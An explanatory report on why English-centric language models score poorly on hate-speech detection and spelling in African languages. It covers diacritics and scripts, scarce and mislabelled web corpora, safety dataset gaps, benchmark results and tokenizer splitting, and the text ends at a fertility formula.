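# Why English-centric language models do poorly on toxicity and spelling in African languages

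## The languages, their spelling systems and the measures used

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next piece of a text. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people also use them to translate, correct writing and identify harmful social media posts. Most of the text they learn from is English. Their performance in other languages is uneven, and they perform poorly in the languages of Africa, of which there are more than 2,000. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives scores by world region for three models from 2024 and 2025 (Gemma 3, Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o). African languages had the lowest average score with all three.

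The gap appears in two kinds of task. The first is judging toxicity, which covers hate speech and abusive language. The second is orthography, a language's writing system and spelling conventions. Models must read and write text in which a dot under a letter can change the word.

### English-centric models and low-resource languages

An English-centric model is one whose training text and safety training are mostly in English, even if it accepts other languages. Safety training teaches a model what to refuse and what counts as harmful. Because the label describes how a model was trained, an English-centric model can still do well in a few African languages. Azime and colleagues, for example, apply the label to Gemini 2.0, which sorted Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones.

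A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets (collections of examples that people have marked with the right answer), however many people speak it. Yorùbá, spoken in south-western Nigeria and neighbouring Benin and Togo, has about 44 million native speakers, according to Adelani (2022), *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*. CC100-XL, a 2021 collection of web text that Adelani uses for comparison, holds 140 megabytes of Yorùbá and 3,324,450 megabytes of English, nearly 24,000 times as much. It holds 3,040 megabytes of Afrikaans, more than twenty times the Yorùbá total, though Afrikaans has only some 7 million native speakers.

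Adelani attributes the shortage of digital text to colonial rule, schools that punish pupils for speaking indigenous languages, weak language policy, and a lack of basic tools such as spell-checkers and keyboards that can type the correct spelling. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), which examines how researchers use the term "low-resource", adds poor access to digital devices and material in formats that web crawlers cannot collect. A language can have many speakers and plenty of speech and handwriting, but almost no digital text for a model to learn from.

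### How spelling carries meaning

Yorùbá uses the Latin alphabet with diacritics, which are marks added to letters. Accents above vowels show tone, the pitch of the syllable. A grave accent marks low tone, an acute accent marks high tone, and mid tone is usually unmarked. Dots below letters show a different sound, so ẹ, ọ and ṣ are separate letters from e, o and s.

Yorùbá words that differ only in their diacritics look the same when the marks are left out. *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (Adelani, Ruiter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of *ede*, which without marks can mean language, crayfish, trap or balcony, or be the name of a Nigerian town. *Yo-ByT5* (Gali and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of *igba*, which can stand for *igbá* (calabash), *ìgbà* (a time or period), *ìgbá* (garden egg) or *igba* (two hundred). A full sentence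 can have many more readings. *Yorùbá in Unicode* (Túbòsún, 2026) reports at least fifty-five English meanings for the unmarked sentence "Baba mi ni oko nla", including "Father moved inside the big farm" and "My bronze is a big car".

Sentences like that are chosen to be ambiguous, and human readers can normally work out the meaning from context. Orife (2018), in *Attentive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Diacritic Restoration of Yorùbá Language Text*, gives a sense of how common the problem is in running text. In a corpus of about a million words, about 85% of the words carried diacritics. With the marks removed, 32% of the distinct word forms matched two or more marked words. More than 90% of the corpus came from an online Bible, so these percentages may differ in everyday writing.

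Other languages put the meaning in other places:

- Igbo, also of Nigeria, has underdotted vowels as Yorùbá does, but its conventional spelling leaves tone out, as *A Situational Speech Synthesizer for Yoruba* (2026) notes. Even a correctly spelled text can therefore be ambiguous. *Akwa* can be cloth, egg or "to cry", in the example from *OkwuGbé* (2021), a paper on speech recognition.
- Hausa, with roughly 80 million speakers, has the hooked letters ɓ, ɗ, ƙ and ƴ, which people online often replace with plain b, d, k and y. Wali and Nisioi (2025), in *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts*, show a sentence meaning "this is my daughter" turning into "this is my elder sister" through the loss of one hook. Spaces matter too. With *ba shi* run together as *bashi*, "the food is not delicious" becomes "food bought on credit is delicious".
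- Amharic and Tigrinya, spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea, use the Ge'ez script, in which each character stands for a consonant plus a vowel. A writer modifies a base consonant to show one of seven vowels. The script has no capital letters and, as *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025) points out, no sign for doubled consonants, although doubling changes the meaning of Tigrinya words.

Amharic has the opposite problem, with several spellings for one sound. It inherited characters that once stood for different sounds but are now pronounced the same, including four series for *h*. Writers differ in which series they use, according to *Text Normalization for Low-Resource Languages of Africa* (2021), so the same word appears in several forms. A program that compares characters treats these forms as different words.

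Some languages have more than one script. Bambara, spoken in Mali, appears mostly in Latin letters but also in N'ko, a West African script. People write Moroccan Arabic and Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, in both Arabic and Latin letters. Since a model learns from the characters it receives, text in one script may help it little with the other.

A component called the tokenizer cuts text into pieces (tokens) before it reaches a model, so the model does not receive these characters as individual letters. The tokenizer's fertility in a language is the average number of tokens it produces per word.

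### Why most Yorùbá online has no marks

Orife reported in 2018 that the vast majority of Yorùbá text on computers had no diacritics. Professional publishers also omit them, and Adelani and colleagues give the BBC's Yorùbá news pages as an example. Túbòsún recounts that the Yorùbá prayer book of 1850 had none either, and that the secretary of the Church Missionary Society, the British mission behind much early Yorùbá printing, defended the choice on the grounds that marks might hinder people learning to read.

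Computers then made marks tedious to type and unreliable once typed. Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a number, has a single number for ọ and another for ó, but none for an o with both the dot and the accent, so software has to store that letter as two pieces. When a file moves between programs, the accent can shift onto a neighbouring letter or be replaced by an empty box. Vietnamese also stacks marks but avoids this problem because Unicode added its combined letters before it stopped accepting new ones. In its early years, Twitter counted each added mark against its 140-character limit.

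Túbòsún concedes that it is hard to measure how much these faults explain the missing marks, and keyboards have improved. Some people get around the problem by respelling Yorùbá by ear as if it were English, writing *wayrey* for *wèrè*, "mad person", and *jor* for the word for "please". *Wèrè* is a plausible insult, and a toxicity filter that has learned only the dictionary spelling may miss *wayrey*.

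All this makes the 140 megabytes of Yorùbá web text even less useful than the figure suggests. Adelani and colleagues note that a translation system trained on unmarked Yorùbá might still learn to work out the meaning from context and produce good English, but it cannot learn to write correct Yorùbá, because correct Yorùbá is not in its training data.

### Three ways transfer can fail

Cross-lingual transfer means using an ability in one language after learning it mainly from data in another. A model that learned to recognise insults from English posts relies on this transfer when it judges posts in isiZulu. Transfer can fail at three points, which need different remedies.

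**The model does not understand the text.** Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in many African languages and used automatic language identification to check whether it replied in the language of the prompt. It did for Swahili, but for Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo, Bambara and several others it often refused or replied in English. This is a rough test of understanding, since a model that understood a Fon prompt perfectly but answered in English would also fail.

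A model can understand the words in a post and still misjudge it by applying norms learned from English. The Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, as Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) report in *AfriHate*, a collection of labelled posts in 15 African languages. A model that correctly reads the word as "friend" and judges the post as it would an English post about a friend will miss the insult, because it doesn't know who says the word to whom, and where.

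General-purpose models make many spelling errors in Yorùbá and Hausa. Gali and Muhammad asked OpenAI's gpt-oss:120b to restore the diacritics in Yorùbá sentences. It got 28.42% of the marked letters wrong, compared with 10.14% for their own Yo-ByT5, a model about one four-hundredth the size that they trained only for this task. They tried one prompt, once, so better prompting might narrow the gap. Wali and Nisioi asked GPT-5.1, a newer model, to correct misspelled Hausa sentences. Its output still needed about 27 word corrections per 100 words, compared with about 8 for a small translation model they had trained on the task. The comparison favours the small model, which was trained on the same kind of artificial errors as those in the test.

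When a model misjudges a hateful post, the error alone does not show which failure caused it. One way to find out is to give the model a good English translation of the same post. If it then judges the post correctly, it probably had trouble reading the original, unless the translator explained a local word in the translation.

### Hate, abusive and neutral

In this field, hate speech means an attack on a person or group because of an identity such as ethnicity, religion or gender. Abusive language is insulting or offensive wording that does not target an identity, such as swearing or name-calling. Neutral text is neither hateful nor abusive. Native speakers labelled the tweets in *AfriHate* with these three classes and recorded the identity attacked in each hateful tweet. They counted politics as a possible target, so their "hate" class is broader than one limited to ethnicity, religion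 and gender.

One of their milder examples shows how the labels differ. The tweet begins "what of apc", a question about a Nigerian political party, and continues *oloriburuku ni gbogbo yin*, which they translate as "everyone there is unfortunate". It counts as hate because it attacks people for their party. The same insult aimed at one person over a football match would be abusive, and the question about the party would be neutral on its own. The tweet also switches from English to Yorùbá typed without diacritical marks. Mixing languages in one conversation, post or sentence is called code-switching, and it is common on African social media.

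### How researchers test and score the models

In zero-shot prompting, the researcher describes the task without giving any solved examples. In few-shot prompting, the instructions include a few. Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task, such as several thousand labelled tweets. Continued pretraining is further training on unlabelled text, in this case in African languages.

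The commonest score for sorting tweets is macro-F1. It starts from two questions about each class. Precision is the share of the tweets the model put in the class that belong there. Recall is the share of the tweets belonging there that the model found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the classes, each counting equally however few tweets it has.

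Suppose a test has 100 tweets: 50 neutral, 45 abusive and 5 hateful. A model labels every neutral and abusive tweet correctly but calls all five hateful ones abusive, so its accuracy is 95%. For the neutral class, F1 is 1. For the abusive class, recall is 1 and precision is 45 ÷ 50 = 0.90, which gives an F1 of about 0.95. For the hate class, F1 is 0 because the model found no hateful tweets. Macro-F1 is the mean of the three scores, (1 + 0.95 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.65. The model's failure to detect hate speech lowers macro-F1 much more than it lowers accuracy.

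Real results look much like this. The Yorùbá part of *AfriHate* has 4,879 tweets, of which 150 are hateful. AfroXLMR-76L, a model pretrained on African languages, did well on two classes after fine-tuning on this set and almost completely missed the third. GPT-4o, with 20 solved examples in its prompt, reached nearly the same macro-F1 in isiXhosa by a quite different route. (Scores here run from 0 to 100.)

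| Model and language | Abusive F1 | Hate F1 | Neutral F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroXLMR-76L, Yorùbá | 84.24 | 6.90 | 80.95 | 57.36 |
| GPT-4o, isiXhosa | 70.82 | 38.46 | 63.94 | 57.74 |

A macro-F1 in the high fifties can come from a model that is mediocre on every class, or from one that is good on every class except the one people most want it to catch. Distinguishing the two requires the score for each class.

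Two other measures are used where macro-F1 does not fit. Average precision measures how well a system ranks rare hateful posts above the rest, and chrF++ scores a translation by how many character and word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

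## How much African-language text models are trained on, and how scores follow it

The 140 megabytes of Yorùbá came from a 2021 collection of web text. Such collections have grown enormously since, but African languages still make up very little of them. Azime and colleagues counted documents in Wikipedia and FineWeb2, two common sources of training text for multilingual models. Researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL built FineWeb2 from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Even though FineWeb2 leaves out English, which has its own companion corpus, African languages account for less than 0.5% of its documents. Russian alone accounts for 13.3%, at least 26 times the share of all African languages combined.

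On Wikipedia, 53 of the 341 active language editions are in African languages. Together they hold under 5% of more than 65 million articles, about as many as the German edition. The African-language text is also concentrated in a few languages. Egyptian Arabic leads by a wide margin on Wikipedia, and Moroccan Arabic leads by a wide margin in FineWeb2. Afrikaans is second in both. Swahili, the most widely spoken indigenous African language, is third on Wikipedia and fourth in FineWeb2. The Arabic varieties and Afrikaans have large relatives elsewhere (Standard Arabic and Dutch), but most languages south of the Sahara do not.

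Large models now train on trillions of tokens, and even Swahili has little text by that standard. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, wanted to compare their corpus with four older ones by training a small model on 30 billion Swahili tokens from each, but none of the four had that much without heavy repetition.

The type of text matters as well as the amount. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language and script combinations, more than half the documents come from websites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. A model that learned a language from scripture and encyclopedia articles has probably seen few of the insults, nicknames and improvised spellings that people use on social media.

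### How software decides what counts as African text

Web pages do not come with reliable language labels, so all the FineWeb2 counts depend on a program called a language identifier. Most identifiers that are fast enough for a whole web crawl work on short sequences of characters. They learn from labelled text how often each sequence occurs in each language, then label each new page with its most likely language and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Corpus builders keep the pages that score above some threshold.

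A language identifier can only label a page with one of the languages it covers. CLD3, which Google used to build the mC4 corpus, covers 107 languages, while GlotLID, which Penedo and colleagues used, covers about 1,880. A page in a language the identifier doesn't cover is either dropped or labeled as a language it resembles.

The threshold matters too. The builders of mC4 kept pages that scored above 0.7 in every language. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on text from different thresholds and found that the best value varied a lot: above 0.8 for Russian and Arabic, but about 0.3 for Swahili. They settled on a formula that adapts to each language's scores:

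threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median score − standard deviation))

The identifier gave most of its Swahili labels very low confidence scores, so even a threshold of 0.3 removed almost 65% of the pages it had labelled Swahili.

A rare language's corpus can also fill up with text from a more common language, even when the language identifier is accurate. Suppose a crawl contains a billion English pages and 10,000 Wolof pages. An identifier that finds every Wolof page and mistakes only one English page in 10,000 for Wolof will label 110,000 pages as Wolof, and 100,000 of them will be English. On a test with equal numbers of English and Wolof pages, the same identifier would look almost perfect. Penedo and colleagues report that text from a bigger language sometimes makes up more than 90% of a small language's corpus. To remove it, they listed words common in one language and rare in others.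 In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the listed words, and they filtered those corpora again.

For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to label lines from real web pages in 109 language varieties, then ran eight language identifiers on them. GlotLID had a macro-F1 of 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it supports. AfroLID, an identifier built for African languages, fell from 67.9 to 43.5. Many of the errors come from lines that contain little except names and numbers. GlotLID labelled the English title of a Fauré piano quartet as Afrikaans, a French line about Calvin Klein as Northern Sotho, and an Uzbek page of birthday messages as Hausa. Errors like these add text in other languages to African-language corpora.

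A language identifier usually gives a page or a line a single label, even if the text mixes languages. The *AfriHate* tweet that begins in English and ends in Yorùbá would go whole into one language's data, or into neither. The FineWeb2 pipeline also set aside every page that an older identifier scored above 0.65 as English before GlotLID labelled the rest, so a Nigerian page with plenty of English in it may never reach the Yorùbá or Pidgin section. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tried to remove stray English lines from their own data, their tool mistook so many Nigerian Pidgin, Shona and Southern Sotho lines for English that they exempted those languages.

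A language identifier that works on character sequences probably relies heavily on letters such as ẹ and ọ to recognise Yorùbá, particularly if it learned the language from carefully spelled religious text. Most Yorùbá pages are written without these marks, so they lack much of what distinguishes Yorùbá from other languages in the Latin alphabet. *CommonLID* does not measure this effect, because it does not score marked and unmarked Yorùbá separately. Its lines also came from pages that existing identifiers had already picked out. If identifiers overlook unmarked Yorùbá, it will be missing from both the test and the corpora, and the web contains more Yorùbá than the counts suggest.

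There is some direct evidence that Somali text is undercounted. *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026) tested three language identifiers on 200 samples, 40 of them Somali. fastText's 176-language model recognised only 3 of the 40. GlotLID missed 11, labelling them as Fulfulde, Oromo, Kinyarwanda, Wolof or Bambara. The oldest tool, langdetect, scored highest, though its lead over GlotLID is within the margin of error. The test is small, with 40 Somali samples and one annotator, but 3 out of 40 is too low to be chance. This is worrying because CC-100, another widely used corpus, was sorted with the fastText model.

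Closely related languages are even harder to tell apart. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*, a 2026 survey, describes *AfroScope* (2026), which covers 640 African languages and adds a second model to separate only the most easily confused ones. The second model raised macro-F1 on those languages by 1.57 points.

### What auditors found inside the corpora

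Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, were among the first to check what language identifiers had let through. Their 51 volunteers read up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora in five large collections and marked each line as acceptable, in the wrong language, or not language at all (a string of product codes, for example). In collections of paired translations, they also marked pairs that did not match. Fewer than half the lines were usable in 87 of the 205 corpora, including 15 with no usable lines.

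African languages were among the worst, including Bambara, Fula, Lingala, Luganda, Oromo, Shona, Somali, Tswana and Wolof. Much of the Shona section of mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the Hawaiian section was Twi, a Ghanaian language. Crawlers had collected the Kinyarwanda and Twi pages, but the language identifier had no label for either language, so people training models in those languages couldn't use the text.

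Such faults were easy to overlook because developers mostly checked big languages. If every sentence in the mC4 audit counts equally, 92.7% of the text is acceptable. If every language counts equally, the figure is 72.4%. (The difference between accuracy and macro-F1 is of the same kind.)

Filtering one of the translation collections again with a better language identifier raised the share of genuine Lingala from 8% to 80% and of Oromo from 2% to 33%. It also discarded half the genuine sentences, leaving about 3,000 sentences of Lingala and 1,000 of Oromo from some 22,000.

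The samples were small, and people who did not speak the language judged many of them. When Kreutzer and colleagues compared the two groups on one collection, non-speakers agreed with speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was acceptable. These judgments are good enough to identify a corpus full of junk, but the exact percentages are rough.

Newer audits often cover one language at a time, as *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) does for the Slovak part of FineWeb2. Dahir examined the Somali section of HPLT v2, a multilingual web corpus that its makers had already cleaned. Exact copies made up 17.3% of its documents, and 10.7% of the rest were near copies. A repair tool found at least one garbled character in 56.1% of the documents that survived a first round of cleaning. Wrong-language text was much rarer, with only 0.21% of the documents in Dahir's combined Somali sources failing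 the language check. That suggests mislabelling has become rarer in the larger African corpora, although the check relied on an automatic language identifier, which can make mistakes, and smaller languages may be in a worse state.

Dahir cleaned the text by scoring each document on how many of its five-character sequences also appear in Somali Wikipedia, then dropping the lowest-scoring 15%. Dahir acknowledges that this penalises news stories with many Somali names. It would presumably also penalise slang and phonetic spelling, which are common in abusive posts.

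### Data for safety training and testing

Models can learn a language from raw text, but they need labelled examples to learn what is harmful in it, and researchers need test prompts to check the result. For African languages, both are even scarcer than raw text. Azime and colleagues sorted African languages by how ready they are for safety benchmarks, using text counts, translation scores, number of speakers and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. They put 15 languages in the top group, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Yorùbá and Igbo, 10 in the next and 33 in the third. Nearly all of Africa's other 2,000 or so languages fell into the lowest group because they are missing from FLORES-200, a standard translation test.

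A language in the top group may still lack good safety data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examines 20 datasets for Hausa, Swahili or French. Counting each language within a dataset separately, it has seven entries for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French. For each of six kinds of harm, it checks whether any dataset has native material, meaning text that people wrote in the language or collected from it, rather than translated into it.

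| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translation only | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, partly | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted translation only | Native |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

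For both African languages, data on toxicity is less scarce than data on other harms. French has no native misinformation data, while Swahili has some because researchers collected tweets around a Kenyan election. The amount of data evidently depends on local research interests as well as the size of a language.

Developers can also use less data than the number of datasets suggests. Three collections contain native Hausa text with labels for hateful or offensive language. One of them, NaijaOffens, was announced with 17,150 tweets but never released. Another, HOC, is available only on request, and its paper does not state its size. Four Swahili collections draw on an overlapping pool of tweets with different labels, so adding up their sizes counts some of the same text several times, and a model's results on two of them are not independent.

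Translation can fill gaps in African-language data, but unevenly. UbuntuGuard, a 2026 safety dataset, translated similar English material into Hausa and Swahili through the same steps and set 70 as the lowest acceptable score on an automatic quality measure. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30, while the Hausa ones scored 66.37 but were released anyway. The conversations in the dataset scored 96.99 and 93.31 in the two languages, so the weakness is specific to Hausa policy text.

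Onuoha and colleagues also found that every dataset they examined uses the Latin alphabet, so there was no safety data for people who write Hausa in Ajami, an Arabic-based script. One person made each judgement, though the whole team reviewed the doubtful ones.

Research papers show a similar bias towards English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, surveyed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the main conferences and workshops on language processing. They found 6 English-only safety papers in 2020 and 1 that covered any other language. In 2024 they found 118 and 35. They describe this as a widening gap, which is true in absolute numbers, but the share of papers that look beyond English changed little between 2023 (24%) and 2024 (23%). African languages are a small part of that share and appear mainly in studies of many languages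 at once. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers never mentioned that they were about English.

The survey picked out papers whose abstracts contain "safe" or "safety". Papers on hate speech often use neither word, so the survey probably undercounts papers on toxicity in African languages.

### How far scores fall below English

Azime and colleagues compared models on AfroBench-Lite, which has seven tests in English and 14 African languages. The tests cover recognising what a user wants, sorting texts by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, general knowledge, mathematics, and translation from English or French. The table shows the average score over the seven tests, from 0 to 100.

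| Model (year) | English | African average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (2024) | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are successive Google models with the same number of parameters, so they give the fairest comparison over time. The gap shrank by about ten points in the year between them, almost entirely because African-language scores rose. The exception was translation into African languages, where the score fell from 39.1 to 33.1.

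The English reading comprehension scores look odd, though. GPT-4.1 scored 73.9 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.0, while the older and smaller Gemma 2 scored 93.4. GPT-4.1 is unlikely to read English worse than Gemma 2. More likely, the larger models sometimes gave their answers in a form that the scoring program did not accept. Azime and colleagues also list a score of 25.0 for Llama 4 on the same English test, about what random guessing earns with four answer choices. If GPT-4.1 had matched Gemma 2 in English reading and nothing else had changed, its overall gap would be nearly 17 points. Its African reading scores may have the same fault, so the true gap is uncertain by a few points either way.

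The size of the gap also depends on the task. In African languages, GPT-4.1 was 3.4 points worse at recognising what a user wants and 4.9 points worse at sorting text by topic, but 21.0 points worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another, 22.5 at mathematics and 25.8 at translation. A model may be able to sort text by topic from a few familiar words, but reasoning requires understanding the whole sentence, and translating into a language requires writing it correctly. Judging whether a post is hateful seems closer to the harder tasks, because a single word or its target can change the answer. None of the seven tests measures toxicity or spelling, so AfroBench-Lite gives only indirect evidence of how models do on either.

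The table ends with models from early 2025, well behind the best of late 2026, so it shows the gap narrowing from 2024 to 2025 but not whether that has continued. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models on language identification, which extends the comparison slightly later. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a macro-F1 of 89.0 on 76 widely supported languages and 57.3 on African ones, a gap of 31.7 points. GPT-5, from 2025, had 91.8 and 66.6, a smaller but still large gap of 25.2 points.

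### Does more text bring better scores?

If a shortage of text causes the gap, languages with more text should score higher. Azime and colleagues checked this for the 14 African languages, comparing GPT-4o's scores with the amount of text each language has in FineWeb2, both relative to English. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.85 for sorting by topic and 0.64 for translation. Swahili, which has the most text, scored highest, followed by Zulu and Hausa. Languages with little text, such as Wolof, scored lowest.

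Fourteen languages is a very small sample, as Azime and colleagues acknowledge. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.64 from 14 points is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. For 0.85 the range is about 0.55 to 0.95, so it is fairly safe to infer some link for topic sorting.

The quality of the text seems to matter too. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit of 21 languages from around the world with the scores of a translation model trained on similar web data. Scores for translation into English had a correlation of 0.66 with the amount of text, 0.44 with the share of acceptable sentences, and 0.73 with their product, which estimates the number of good sentences. The difference between 0.66 and 0.73 is too small to mean much with 21 languages.

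These correlations do not show that more text causes higher scores, because languages with more text on the web also differ in other ways that could raise their scores. Afrikaans has a great deal of text for its number of speakers, but it is also closely related to Dutch, more distantly related to English, and written in the Latin alphabet with few unusual letters. A model would probably do well in Afrikaans with much less text. Nigerian Pidgin draws most of its vocabulary from English, so a model can apply much of what it learned from English text. Wolof has little text and no such ties to English or Dutch.

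Amharic shows that the amount of training text cannot fully explain the scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted Amharic text by topic nearly as well as English, but its score dropped sharply in translation, even though it was trained on the same amount of Amharic in both cases. Azime and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from how tokenizers split the Ge'ez script. Yorùbá also scored low in translation, which they attribute to known errors in the test sentences.

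OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's training data, so FineWeb2 is only a proxy for it. FineWeb2's counts come from a language identifier that makes more mistakes on small languages, so they are least reliable where text is scarcest. To find out how much of the gap in scores comes from a lack of text, researchers have to change the training text and keep everything else the same, for example by giving an existing model continued pretraining in one language and testing it before and after.

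## How tokenizers split African-language text

A tokenizer can produce only the tokens in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and a model learns and predicts only those tokens. Developers choose the vocabulary before they train the model, and changing it afterwards is difficult. Azime and colleagues suspected that Amharic's translation scores are low partly because tokenizers split Ge'ez characters. Whether they are right depends on how developers build the vocabulary and how the extra tokens from splitting affect a model.

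### Learning a vocabulary by merging pairs

Most models use subword tokens. Frequent words get a token of their own, and the tokenizer builds rarer words from several pieces. Models use subwords because a vocabulary of whole words would fail on every misspelling and new word, and a vocabulary of single characters, though it can spell anything, turns texts into long sequences of tokens. *MoVoC* (2025), a paper on tokenizers for languages in the Ge'ez script, points out that the computation needed for self-attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the number of tokens.

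Tokenizers most often learn their pieces through byte-pair encoding, which works on bytes, the units in which computers store text. In UTF-8, the usual storage format, each letter of the English alphabet takes one byte and any other letter takes two or more.

1. Start with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte.
2. Go through a large sample of text and count how often each pair of tokens occurs side by side.
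3. Add the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and put that token in place of the pair throughout the sample.
4. Count again, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

*Pearl-Chat* (2026), which describes a language model built for Luganda, stops at 8,192 tokens. GPT-5's vocabulary has about 200,000.

Suppose the sample contains the English words "the" 100 times, "then" 30 times and "hen" 10 times, and the Yorùbá word *èdè*, "language", twice. The pair h + e occurs 140 times, so "he" becomes the first new token. The next three merges are t + he (130 times), the + n (30) and he + n (10). Each English word is now a single token, but *èdè* is still five separate bytes. Its most frequent pair, the two bytes of è, occurs only four times, so it would be merged fifth.

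Tokenizer training treats all languages alike, so a language's share of the training sample determines how many merges it gets. If African languages are as scarce in the sample as they are on the web, the vocabulary will fill with English words and word endings long before most Yorùbá or Amharic ones are added.

The tokenizer can always encode rare text as bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) distinguishes two designs. In a byte-level tokenizer, a token can contain any run of bytes, including part of a character. In a byte-fallback tokenizer, such as those of Llama 2 and Mistral's early models, every token is made of complete characters, except for single-byte tokens used for characters missing from the vocabulary.

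### Yorùbá and Amharic words as bytes

Unicode often allows two ways to store the same accented letter. For example, è can be one character, or it can be a plain e followed by a combining mark, a separate character that adds the grave accent. The two look identical on screen.

| Word | How the computer stores it | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ede* (unmarked) | Plain letters | 3 | 3 |
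| *èdè*, "language" | Accented letters as single characters | 3 | 5 |
| *èdè* | Letters plus combining marks | 5 | 7 |
| *ọ̀rẹ́*, "friend" | Dotted letters as single characters, plus combining accents | 5 | 11 |
| *ọ̀rẹ́* | Letters plus combining dots and accents | 7 | 11 |
| ሰላም (*selam*), "peace", a greeting | One character per consonant and vowel | 3 | 9 |

When è is stored as one character, *èdè* is the byte sequence 195 168 100 195 168. When the letter and its accent are stored separately, it is 101 204 128 100 101 204 128. The two sequences share only the byte 100, the letter d. French and Italian use è often, so a large vocabulary probably has a token for the pair 195 168, which reduces the first form to three tokens or fewer. The pair never occurs in the second form, so that token doesn't help there. A model trained on one form may therefore not recognise the word in the other. Developers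 can avoid this by remembering to convert all text to one form, a step called normalisation.

Even the compact form of *ọ̀rẹ́* needs combining marks, because Unicode has no single characters for its vowels, which each have a dot below and a tone accent. Vietnamese also uses ọ and ẹ and has far more web text than Yorùbá, so these letters probably already have tokens. The tokenizer is much less likely to have merged the tone accents with other characters.

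Ge'ez characters need no combining marks, but each takes three bytes in UTF-8. The Amharic word *selam* has three characters, with the bytes 225 136 176, 225 136 139 and 225 136 157. If the tokenizer's training sample contained too little Amharic for it to learn any merges of these bytes, the word takes nine tokens. If it learned to merge the shared first two bytes, 225 136, into one token, the word takes six.

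*EXECUTE* (2025), a test of how well models handle the characters and words inside their tokens, found that tokenizers split most Amharic characters into bytes, so each character took three tokens. *Amharic LLaMA and LLaVA* (2024) describes the same problem in Meta's Llama 2 and addresses it by adding 19,008 tokens learned from Amharic text to the vocabulary, then continuing to train the model on Amharic.

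Splitting does not always hurt performance, however. Amharic was the lowest-resource of the eight main languages in *EXECUTE*, yet models scored nearly perfectly on it. *EXECUTE* attributes this partly to the models' poor knowledge of Amharic. Models do well at reversing or removing characters when the characters are in separate tokens and the models have no learned expectation of which word should result. Restoring missing Yorùbá diacritics, by contrast, requires knowing the words.

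### A splitting rule that cuts words at their accents

Most tokenizers split text into chunks, roughly words, before merging starts, and they never merge across chunks. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a word chunk is an unbroken run of letters, a rule many later developers copied. Unicode classes combining accents as marks rather than letters, so the rule splits a word at every one. *Ọ̀rẹ́* becomes four chunks: Ọ, the grave accent, rẹ, and the acute accent. The word therefore needs at least four tokens, however much Yorùbá the tokenizer's training sample contains.

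In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) measured this effect in Nepali, which writes most vowels as marks on consonants. They trained tokenizers on samples that were 5% to 95% Nepali. Across that range, the number of tokens per Nepali word changed by 1.7% under the letters-only rule and by 33.9% under a rule that accepted both letters and marks. When half the sample was Nepali, the letters-only rule produced 4.78 tokens per word and the new rule produced 1.58. Before finding the cause, they had twice added more Nepali text, because a shortage of data is the usual explanation for problems with a low-resource language.

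None of the languages in their comparison is African. They report that the letters-only rule makes no difference in the Latin script, because ordinary Latin text has no combining marks once normalised. Fully marked Yorùbá is an exception, because words such as *ọ̀rẹ́* keep combining marks after normalisation. The rule doesn't affect Amharic, because Unicode counts its characters as letters. GPT-4o's tokenizer, which GPT-5 also uses, accepts marks. But 63.3% of the most-downloaded text-generation models that Regmi and colleagues could classify on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had the letters-only rule, so developers who adapt an open model to Yorùbá may well inherit it.

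### Tokens per word on current tokenizers

The formula for fertility is:

F = tokens ÷ words

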